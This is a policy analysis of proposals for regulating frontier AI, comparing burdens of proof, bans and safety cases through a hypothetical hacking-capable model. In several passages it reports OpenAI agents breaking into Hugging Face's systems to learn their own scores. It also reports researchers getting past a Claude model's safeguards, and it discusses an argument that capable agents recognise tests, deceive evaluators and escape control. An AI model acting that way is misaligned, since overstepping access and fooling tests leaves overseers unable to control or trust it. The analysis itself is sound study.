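OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build a model beyond an agreed level of capability, rather than before they release it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). There would be a series of such thresholds, and the first would concentrate on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI finds models harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

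The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of *N* tokens an overall probability of *P*, then:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*N*)

A lower figure is better. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity would be an awkward trigger fact. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2^(−3000). One model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its perplexity is 8. The other divides it into 1,500 tokens, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the passage no better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. M might therefore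 become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI suggests using other tests as well, which M would certainly need.

Pachocki had proposed common limits in an essay eight days earlier but had not specified the first limit, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The November proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. In September, OpenAI had said that the international standards it wanted would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. The developer would bear the burden of proof, but nobody has yet said who would decide whether it had met that burden. If the developer decided for itself, the arrangement would resemble the European code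 of practice, under which a company judges its own model report before release.

### Persuading a judge that a model is dangerous

Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a model's foreseeable harm exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk must also be imminent, whereas Baker Botts describes the required risk as "near-term".

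The difference could decide M's case. The regulator mainly fears that, over several years, somebody will combine M with other software to carry out an attack. Such an attack is foreseeable, but a judge could hardly call it imminent on the day of release. If the developer published M's weights that day, the government could not recall them later, when an attack was imminent.

Outside evaluators would examine each developer periodically and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

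The reported test specifies how much harm the government must foresee, but not how likely the harm must be. Wasil and colleagues give exact probabilities but describe the harms loosely, for example as "a major national security risk". A judge or regulator would need both a defined level of harm and a probability threshold. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar attack counted as a foreseeable risk, Anthropic's draft would be stricter than it looks, although the imminence requirement would still protect M.

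Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that criminals would use for fraud. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that a House discussion draft uses the same thresholds to define the catastrophic risks that a developer's safety plan must cover. They are less of a problem there because a developer can write a plan for a billion-dollar attack without anyone proving that one is coming, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government has to prove the risk before it can act.

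The detailed proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were closer to the later bill than to aviation regulation. The government could stop a model if it determined, in light of an outside assessment, that the risks were unacceptable. Amodei had seemed to want a stricter system, because he also proposed to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, and to block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the agency's standards, and if the evidence is inconclusive the aircraft doesn't carry passengers.

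Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in the same month, offers legislators several options, one of which divides the burden of proof. Under that option, the developer would have to test its models, publish reports and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency could act if a report was missing, or if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access. Otherwise it could act only if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe. In legal terms, the developer would have the burden of production and the government the burden of persuasion.

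An optional safeguard in the framework would bar the regulator from relying on its own assessment of the risk, so it could not use its 40% confidence that M is too dangerous. The regulator could still argue that the testers had too little time with M, and seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected this. The October draft seems to remove that option, because it would let the government block a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft also omits one of the framework's four kinds of risk, automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

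According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. That bill would also authorize the government to halt dangerous deployments.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) summarises them. They include risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, which would help with the gap that the break-in at Hugging Face exposed. Another principle would allow a block on training or release if a model's capabilities passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). M's skill at hacking could then be a trigger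 fact. The effect would depend on whether the developer had to prove that its safeguards were good enough or the government had to prove that they weren't.

Amodei also wants to let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, whereas the October draft would override some state laws. People negotiating with Anthropic could reasonably ask which version it supports.

A state can also go to court without waiting for Congress. Florida has asked for a court order halting the development of ChatGPT until approved safeguards exist. To get such an order before trial, the state would normally bear the initial burden of showing that it is likely to win the case and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. If it succeeded, the burden would in effect pass to OpenAI, which could not resume development until its safeguards satisfied whoever approves them. The court would then be acting much like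 a licensing agency, probably without an agency's technical staff.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw two models without following any of these procedures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June 2026. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using them, citing an alleged way to bypass the models' security features. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, claiming that it could not comply any other way.

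The Commerce Department had used export controls, which mainly restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that could exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. Hospitals would want M for this kind of work, so a regulator could not remove the danger by banning the use of M to look for flaws.

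By 18 June the White House and Anthropic had reportedly begun drafting a joint framework for assessing risks (Miami Herald, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The models had been unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Dean Ball criticised the government's approach that month in *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He said the post did not represent OpenAI's views. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that set up a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was officially voluntary, but Ball thought it had become a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even officials. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until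 they had a standard. He also worried that the standard might be secret, or out of date within months.

Ball was too pessimistic about Fable 5, since the government allowed it back fairly quickly, but his criticism of the missing standard still holds. Anthropic said the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook, so M's developer could learn little from it about which tests to run. In practice, the developer bore the burden of persuasion without knowing exactly what it had to prove or to what standard.

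The government can fairly reply that it had to act before a standard existed. If officials believe a released model is about to help attackers, they can't spend six months on a consultation. That justifies a short emergency suspension, but the reasons for haste weaken with each week the model is off the market. Anthropic's framework suggests that an emergency measure could lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge to suspend Fable 5 at all.

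### A standards body with thirty days

About a month after the suspension, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly procedure in which a new standards body would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. According to TechCentral, the body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for the body, but independent members would hold a majority on its board.

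At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Nobody would bear a burden of proof, because a developer could release its model whatever the tests showed. Bad results might embarrass the developer or worry its customers and insurers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts this is enough. He points out that comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

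Once the tests had proved reliable, Hassabis would require frontier models to pass them before going on sale in the United States. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. It is less clear whether a model could go on sale if the testers were still unsure after 30 days. If it could, the burden would return to the testers. The law could allow one extension for a stated reason, such as the developer having delayed a test.

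OpenAI also wants voluntary standards while Congress decides. *The AI policy window is open*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), proposes starting with monitoring. It says developers should be required to watch for models that ignore human instructions or established limits, and to demonstrate that their safeguards work. It presents industry standards as an addition to mandatory federal rules, not a replacement.

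### Objections to putting the burden on developers

Large companies can more easily afford to meet a burden of proof. If the evidence for M costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million spends 20%. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that such rules let established laboratories write the law and shut out everyone else (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Lehane argues that large laboratories already set most of their own rules, so public standards would take some power away from them.

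Exempting small companies protects competition, but it can leave dangerous models uncovered. If a company with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget built M, Anthropic's framework would not apply, even though M would be just as good at hacking. For a model that could plausibly cause grave harm, it would be better for the government to pay for some of a small company's tests than to exempt the model.

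Le Pogam also worried about who would control the regulator. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after the Fable 5 order that the government could use export controls against any company "that becomes inconvenient". That risk is a good reason to publish standards and let developers appeal quickly to a court. It doesn't show that the government must bear the burden of proof, since a court can overrule an agency that unfairly rejects a developer's evidence even when the developer bears the burden.

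Delay is expensive because, as Ball explained, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If M has six such months, a 30-day review takes away a sixth of them. The loss is much smaller if competing models have to wait too. OpenAI made this argument for common standards after pausing work on its most capable models in September. Recent events support it, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

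Ball's other objection to delay, that developers need large-scale use by real customers to improve their safeguards, is harder to answer. A limited release to vetted security firms would provide some of this experience, but these firms don't behave like the general public, let alone criminals. The regulator might therefore allow wider access in stages, provided the developer could withdraw it.

In the United States, a developer may also argue that an approval rule violates freedom of speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a law that required a state board to approve every film before anyone showed it. The Supreme Court held that the censor had to prove that a film lacked constitutional protection, and had to approve the film or go to court quickly. Anthropic's draft would fit these conditions quite well, but affirmative safety would not. In 1999 a federal appeals court applied similar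 reasoning to export licences for encryption source code, but later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case.

Supporters of an approval rule can reply that breaking into a hospital's network is conduct, even if a program does it by writing text. That reply seems convincing for M if the rule concerns its hacking skill, but it would be much less convincing for a chatbot that a regulator wanted to keep off the market because of its political opinions.

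Finally, a foreign competitor may not wait. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, and Amodei himself thinks that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. How much time a rule loses depends on what it delays. A 30-day review before each public release makes every release 30 days late, but the delays don't add up if the developer can keep working on the next model. Amodei has also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors, and those delays could add up. In the worst case, where no other work can proceed during the wait, four generations of models with a 90-day wait each would take 360 days longer. Amodei would try to preserve the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

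Hassabis's rule would apply to foreign models sold in the United States, so American companies would not be at a disadvantage in their home market. Australia's plan of November 2026 would also require approval, so a developer might have to satisfy a regulator abroad even if Congress did nothing. But no regulator can recall a foreign model once anyone can download its weights. The marginal risk of releasing M is small if such a model is as capable as M, but if it is less capable, keeping M off the market still gains some time.

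### Model M under each proposal

The table assumes that M's developer is large enough for the rules to apply, and that the evidence remains inconclusive.

| Proposal | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | What happens to M |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 | The developer | It stays off the market |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's default of unlawfulness, if M counts as high-risk | The developer | It stays off the market until the developer justifies it |
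| OpenAI's capability thresholds | The developer | Unclear, because there is no first threshold and nobody to decide |
| Anthropic's June framework, with limits on the agency's discretion | The government, if the developer has had M properly evaluated | It goes on sale, but the agency may seek to block later models if the testers had too little time |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | The government | It goes on sale, because no attack is imminent |
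| Amodei's November principles | Depends on who must prove that the safeguards match M's capabilities | Someone may block it if its hacking skill passes a threshold |
| Hassabis's standards body, voluntary stage | Nobody bears a legal burden | It goes on sale whatever the tests show |
| Hassabis's standards body, mandatory stage | The developer, if M needs a pass and not just a completed review | It stays off the market until it passes |
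| An order like the one against Fable 5 | The developer, in practice | The developer withdraws it until officials are satisfied |
| A court order like the one Florida wants | The state at first, then the developer if the court grants the order | It goes on sale unless the state persuades the court |

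## When a prohibition does better than a rebuttable rule

A regulator that hears evidence about M will sometimes reach the wrong conclusion, and hearing the evidence takes time and money. A ban avoids both problems but keeps safe models off the market along with dangerous ones. Whether a ban does less harm than hearing the evidence depends on how often the regulator makes mistakes and how bad they are.

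### Fixed rules and open standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished laws by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before anyone acts, as with a ban on releasing any agent that finds more than half of the flaws planted in a set of programs. A standard, such as a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous agents, gets most of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator applies it. Rules usually take more work to write, because the legislature has to study the problem first. Standards usually take more work to apply, because developers need advice on what they mean and a court has to examine each case.

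The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose it costs $20 million to research and write a precise rule for hacking agents, while each case costs $2 million to decide under a standard and almost nothing under the rule. The rule pays for itself after ten cases. If only one such agent appears every few years, the research is probably a waste of money. In the simplest version of Kaplow's model, as Posner (1997) summarises it in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the legislature should choose a standard if writing the rule would cost more than enforcing the standard in all the cases it expects.

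Kaplow also thought that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. M's developer can measure M's score in an afternoon, but it may need months of legal advice to guess what a court will call unreasonable. But a rule based on a fixed score covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

A ban can be written as a rule or as a standard. If it covers "unreasonably dangerous" models, somebody still has to judge each model, so it saves little work compared with a presumption. The invented presumption for M uses a rule as its trigger and something closer to a standard for the rebuttal.

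Standards can also help a regulator learn about compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, imagine a bank regulator that doesn't know how expensive it would be for banks to hold more capital. If it only tells them to take due care, it can infer something about their costs from the amounts they choose. This works well with many small banks, but a standard, unlike a fixed rule, lets a single large bank deliberately hold little capital, knowing that the regulator won't insist on more if a late change would be very expensive.

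Only a few companies train frontier models, so AI regulators are closer to the second situation. If the law required only "adequate safeguards", a developer could leave hacking material in a model's training data and later argue that retraining the model would cost too much. The regulator would do better to announce before training starts that the data must exclude this material.

### Comparing the expected costs

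A simple calculation can compare a ban, a presumption and free release. Let *p* be the chance that a model like M is too dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous one goes on sale, and *B* the benefit the public loses if a safe one does not. The regulator refuses a share *a* of the safe models (false rejection) and approves a share *b* of the dangerous ones (false acceptance). The process costs *c*.

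All the values here are invented: *p* = 0.05, *L* = 1,000, *B* = 10, *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5.

| Form | Expected cost | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | (1 − *p*)*B* | 9.5 |
| Presumption, *b* = 0.2 | *pbL* + (1 − *p*)*aB* + *c* | 11.45 |
| Presumption, *b* = 0.05 | *pbL* + (1 − *p*)*aB* + *c* | 3.95 |
| Free release | *pL* | 50 |

A regulator that wrongly approves one dangerous model in five does slightly more harm than a ban. One that wrongly approves one in twenty does much less. The two forms cost the same when

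*b* = ((1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* − *c*) / (*pL*) = 8.05/50 ≈ 0.16

A stricter regulator approves fewer dangerous models but also refuses more safe ones. With these values, lowering the false acceptance rate *b* by one percentage point saves 0.5, while raising the false rejection rate *a* by one point costs 0.095. It is therefore worth accepting up to five more points of false rejection to remove one point of false acceptance. But if the regulator refuses 95% of safe models, the presumption costs more than the ban even if no dangerous model is approved, because developers are paying for applications that almost always fail.

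With the same values, releasing M does more good than harm on average only if the regulator is more than 99% confident that it is safe enough, because the possible loss is a hundred times the benefit. At 75% confidence, which would just meet a "clear and convincing" standard of proof, the expected loss would be 250 and the expected benefit 7.5. A legislature that believed these figures should not choose that standard for M.

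The best form also changes with *p*. If *b* is 0.05 and the other values stay the same, free release is best when *p* is below about 0.16%, the presumption is best between about 0.16% and 14%, and a ban is best above that. If *p* were 40%, matching the regulator's doubts about M, the presumption would be better than the ban only if the regulator wrongly approved fewer than about 1.2% of dangerous models.

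Posner doubts that legislatures can use such models to choose a form of law. They would need to know so much about harms, precautions and legal costs that they could usually write the right rule directly. They would also have to decide how much to spend on gathering that information, which raises the same problem again. He observes that in practice legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. The comparison for M requires less information than he fears, because any estimate of *p* between 1% and 10% gives the same answer if *b* is about 0.05. But *b* is hard to estimate, since nobody has a record of how often evaluators approve dangerous models.

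A regulator could estimate *b* by giving evaluators models secretly trained to misbehave. If the evaluators caught all of 60 such models, the 95% upper bound on *b* would be about 5%, by the same calculation that applies to a clean safety record. They would have to catch about 250 without a miss to show that *b* was below 1.2%. Even then, the planted models might be easier to catch than real ones.

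### What the comparison leaves out

The calculation assumes that everyone obeys the law and that no foreign developer releases a similar model. If half of the expected loss would happen anyway, because a foreign company publishes an equally dangerous model or somebody ignores the law, the ban would prevent a loss of only 25 instead of 50, and the public would still lose 9.5 in benefits. The presumption would then do better than the ban as long as *b* was below about 0.32. Evasion may also be worse under a ban, because a developer with no lawful way to sell its model has more reason to move abroad.

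A legislature that is unsure of *p* can use its average estimate, because the expected losses rise or fall in proportion to *p*. If it thinks 1% and 9% equally likely, for example, it can use 5%. This doesn't help if legislators disagree about the average itself. If some put it at 0.1% and others at 20%, they would favour different forms of rule even if they agreed about everything else.

As the loss *L* grows without limit, the highest tolerable *b* shrinks towards zero. If *L* were a million, the regulator could wrongly approve no more than about one dangerous model in 6,000. A very large *L* therefore favours a ban, but only if nearly everybody obeys it. If *L* is infinite, any chance of evasion makes the ban's expected loss infinite too, and the calculation can no longer rank the options.

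If the process is slow, its cost *c* may also be far above 0.5. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour approval rules modelled on those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, but concede that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. If *c* rose above 8.55, a ban would do better even if the regulator never approved a dangerous model.

### Developers who apply anyway

The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although developers choose whether to apply and may know more about their models than the regulator does. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion,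 the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it applies. If every company applies, there are twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs, then 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective.

In general, a developer that knows its model is dangerous will still apply if *b* times its profit exceeds its cost of applying. If M would earn $500 million and *b* is 0.05, the developer of a dangerous M can expect to earn $25 million on average by applying. If an application costs $10 million, that leaves an average gain of $15 million. The regulator could deter the developer by lowering *b* below 0.02 or by charging an additional fee of more than $15 million.

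A flat fee would also deter some honest developers, particularly small ones. A deposit refunded on approval would deter fewer of them. At a refusal rate of 95%, a deposit of about $16 million would make the dangerous application unprofitable. The developer of a safe model, with a 10% chance of refusal, would lose $1.6 million on average. The regulator should not keep forfeited deposits, since that would give it a reason to refuse applications.

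Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement that caps a company's earnings according to the strength of its evidence. They measure this strength with an e-value, a score that averages no more than 1 if the product is bad. One possible e-value is the probability of the test results if the product is good, divided by their probability if it is bad. If M's results were twenty times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and its tests cost $10 million, the developer could earn up to $200 million. A company with a bad product would on average earn no more than it had spent on testing. The regulator could apply the same idea to M by allowing sales to a few vetted security firms at first and to more customers as the evidence improved.

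These incentives work only on developers that know or suspect that their model is dangerous. If M's developer believes that M is safe, no fee it can afford will deter it. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) models a related case in which the applicant is also unsure whether its product works and the regulator pays part of the testing costs. Such a subsidy could make sense for a small company with a promising model, though it would also make bluffing cheaper.

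A developer may try more than once. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The presumption for M would then produce a loss of about 20.6, more than twice that of the ban, even if every safe model eventually got through and the extra applications added no loss. With these values, the ban does better once developers make four attempts. To keep the overall chance at 5% over ten attempts, the regulator would have to lower the chance for each attempt to about 0.5%. Repeated tests of an unchanged model are not fully independent, but a developer can retrain its model slightly or choose different testers each time.

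The developer can get the same advantage by running ten tests privately and submitting only the best result. The regulator should therefore require it to register every relevant test before starting, including the tasks and the passing criterion. The regulator would then know whether a passed test was the only one run or one of ten. The United States created a public registry of clinical trials in 1997 and extended it in 2007, partly out of concern that companies withheld bad results. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a milder form of selection, in which people playing researchers could choose their samples to win approval from people playing evaluators. The researchers always benefited from this freedom.

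A requirement to register tests needs a penalty for breaking it. If hiding nine failed tests raises the chance of approval from 5% to 40%, and approval is worth $500 million, concealment is worth about $175 million to the developer. If the developer has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $700 million to deter this, and some developers couldn't pay that much. The regulator could also withdraw approval for the model or bar the developer from applying again.

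Henry and Ottaviani (2014), in the working paper *Research and the Approval Process*, find that the penalty for lying shouldn't be too severe. In their model, the company always exaggerates, but the regulator understands its incentives well enough to work out the truth. The penalty then discourages the company from doing too much research on poor products. A regulator is unlikely to understand M's developer that well, so it would be risky to tolerate some concealment on this basis.

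### When an honest developer stops testing

A developer can also take advantage of the process without hiding anything. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019) assumes that a company reports all its results truthfully but decides when to stop testing. The company continues until the results are good enough to win approval or so discouraging that it gives up. If the regulator can't ask for more research, the company applies as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to approve.

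For M, that point is 99% confidence that the model is safe enough. The expected harm from releasing M then equals the expected benefit, so the public gains nothing on average from an approval. If testing were free, every safe model would eventually pass, but so would 19% of the dangerous ones. The expected loss from those would be 0.05 × 0.19 × 1,000 = 9.5, the same as the expected loss from a ban, so the public would be no better off than under a ban, though the developer would keep its profit.

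A regulator can avoid this by committing to a higher standard before the research starts. Henry and Ottaviani find that this removes both kinds of error if testing is free and nobody minds waiting. But when testing is expensive, companies give up too early and some good products never reach the market. If testing is expensive enough, society does better to let the company decide when to stop the research. This last result probably doesn't carry over to M, because wrongly approving a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one.

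Their model also shows how a rebuttable rule can rationally become a ban. If a product looks poor at the outset and the company's reward isn't too large, a regulator that cares about everyone's costs should set a standard so high that nobody tries to meet it. Any research would cost more than it was worth. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's power to stop a company from testing a drug on people. The agency put on hold 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, and later authorised about half of the ones it had put on hold.

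### Agents that tests cannot clear

All of this assumes that tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones at least some of the time. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, doubt this for one class of system. Their article in *Science*, whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, concerns long-term planning agents, which choose their actions by working out how to achieve a goal over a long period. The argument has four steps:

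1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity.
2. It may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.
3. Testing is therefore unlikely to show whether it is safe.
4. Developers should therefore not be permitted to build it.

The incentive exists because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal if nobody can switch it off or change the goal. Whether training produces an agent that acts on this incentive is an empirical question, and an agent that only plans a few hours ahead may gain little from a long deception. M carries out long tasks but needn't have goals that last beyond them. The attack on Hugging Face gives the argument some support, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems mainly to learn about their own scores, but it doesn't show that they had a long-term plan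 to escape human control.

There is already evidence that some models recognise tests. For the argument to work, the agent must also prefer to behave differently afterwards and be able to keep up the pretence. The presumption can fail even if only some dangerous models manage this. If the regulator wrongly approved 5% of the dangerous models that could not reliably fool it, a ban on M's class would cost less than the presumption once more than about 12% of dangerous models always fooled it. If all of them did, the presumption would cost 51.45, slightly more than free release, because the process would add its own cost and catch nothing.

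The testers could try to make the test indistinguishable from real use, but a test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape is itself dangerous, and without that opportunity a clever enough agent may notice that it is being tested. Cohen and colleagues seem to have both problems in mind, since the abstract in their university record refers to systems that "cannot be safely tested".

The third step is weaker if "testing" means every kind of evidence. Wasil and colleagues accept that a powerful system may recognise a test, but they respond by asking for evidence about its internal workings and its training. For example, they suggest checking whether the developer can predict how the model will behave in situations it hasn't met before. They concede that no known method guarantees that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. A developer could also argue that its agent will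 have no opportunity to escape because it runs in isolation, although "supposedly isolated" agents attacked Hugging Face. So it may be possible to show that such an agent is safe, but the methods available when Wasil and colleagues wrote were not good enough.

An agent that nobody can show to be safe may still be safe, so the last step needs a premise about how the harm from a dangerous agent compares with the benefits lost by banning a safe one. If tests are useless, the legislature must choose between a ban and free release, and the ban has the lower expected loss when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. With the values for M, this is true whenever *p* is above about 1%. Somebody who expected such agents to cure most diseases might put *B* at 1,000, as large as *L*, and would then support a ban only if *p* were above 50%. The conclusion of Cohen and colleagues therefore follows quite easily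 for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than doing without these agents, but not for everybody.

A ban on building these agents is stricter than a ban on releasing them. It also covers harm during development, but it may prevent researchers from finding better ways to test the agents. The law must also identify the agents without relying on a test that they could deliberately fail. This is presumably one reason Cohen and colleagues want strict controls on the resources needed to build them. According to the summary in their database entry, they also propose mandatory reporting. A regulator can count chips without an agent's cooperation, but can't tell from the count whether the developer is training a long-term planner or a translation program.

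Free speech law may also limit such a ban in the United States. Mark and Scher expect approval rules for training and releasing models to survive a free speech challenge. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Congress could therefore probably stop a company from building such an agent more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining how to build one.

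### Choosing a form, and when to change it

A ban is easiest to justify when the public loses almost nothing by it. The European ban on apps that undress people in photographs is an example, since even a cheap approval process would cost more than a "safe" app would be worth. A ban also makes sense when the possible loss is enormous and irreversible and the available tests miss too many dangerous systems. It works best if officials can easily check what it covers and developers can't easily move elsewhere.

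A rebuttable presumption is better when safe systems are valuable and the regulator can recognise most of the dangerous ones. It needs a standard that the regulator announces in advance, a register of tests, and a limit on repeated applications. Free release is reasonable for systems whose worst failures are small or easy to reverse, and for the huge model that only translates novels, because its *p* is tiny.

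The choice between a presumption and a ban can depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies approval together with later withdrawal and liability. If M's developer kept it on its own servers and could switch it off in time to reduce *L* from 1,000 to 200, the presumption would cost 3.45 even at *b* = 0.2, compared with 9.5 for the ban. If the developer published M's weights, *L* would stay at 1,000. A legislature could therefore ban publishing M's weights but let the developer rebut the presumption against selling access to M.

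A ban may also be the better rule only until the tests improve. Suppose the costs in the example recur every year, and evaluators need two years to reduce *b* from 0.2 to 0.05. Over five years, a permanent ban would cost 47.5, a presumption from the start 34.75, and a two-year ban followed by a presumption 30.85. The temporary ban loses this advantage if it stops the research that would have improved the tests, so it should allow evaluators to work with the models under secure conditions.

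The legislature also has to decide what happens if nobody acts when the two years are over. A ban that is subject to review continues until someone lifts it, so a divided Congress might leave it in place long after the tests have improved. If the ban instead lapsed into free release while the tests were still poor, Congress's failure to vote would raise the yearly cost from 9.5 to 50. A ban that lapsed into a presumption would be safer, because the presumption would cost 11.45 a year with the poor tests and 3.95 with the better ones.

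## How a safety case is built

If the law presumes that M is too dangerous to release, its developer has to explain why that is wrong. Test results alone are not enough, because the regulator would have to guess how each one relates to the danger. The UK Ministry of Defence, in a 2007 standard that Feakins and colleagues quote, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to be convincing, understandable and sound, and show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

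The system includes M itself, the filters that check requests, the software that manages accounts and the staff who respond to alerts. If the developer switches off a filter, it is running a different system and has to revise the case. The application is what customers may use M for, which here is finding and repairing flaws in their own software. The operating environment is M running on the developer's servers, with access open to the public. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a case for publishing a model's weights may need more foresight, because the developer can't undo the release.

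The definition doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so somebody has to set that limit separately.

### The steps in order

The developer starts with the scope. It might propose to offer M to the public for six months, with identity checks and filters. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 framework, call this period the deployment window. An evaluator would reassess the system before extending the window. Under the framework, the developer would also justify its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal M's weights, before addressing M's behavior.

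The developer next identifies hazards. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. M's skill at finding flaws is a hazard, and a criminal using M to get into a hospital's network is a hazardous event. The developer also has to consider what many copies of M could do together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, so examining them one at a time would have missed part of the danger.

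Risk criteria should be set before the results are known, or the developer can choose criteria that it already meets. British safety regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop adding precautions only when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. A regulator could combine this test with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit for M is $15 million a year in expected damage. Even if M were already below it, the developer would still have to install a $1 million filter that removed $5 million of expected damage.

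The top claim then combines the scope and the criteria in one falsifiable statement: offering M to the public for six months, with the listed safeguards, adds no more than $15 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks. If the law presumes M too dangerous, this claim would rebut the presumption. It covers only cyberattacks, so Goemans and colleagues would have separate cases for biological weapons and loss of control, plus a claim that the combined risks are still acceptable.

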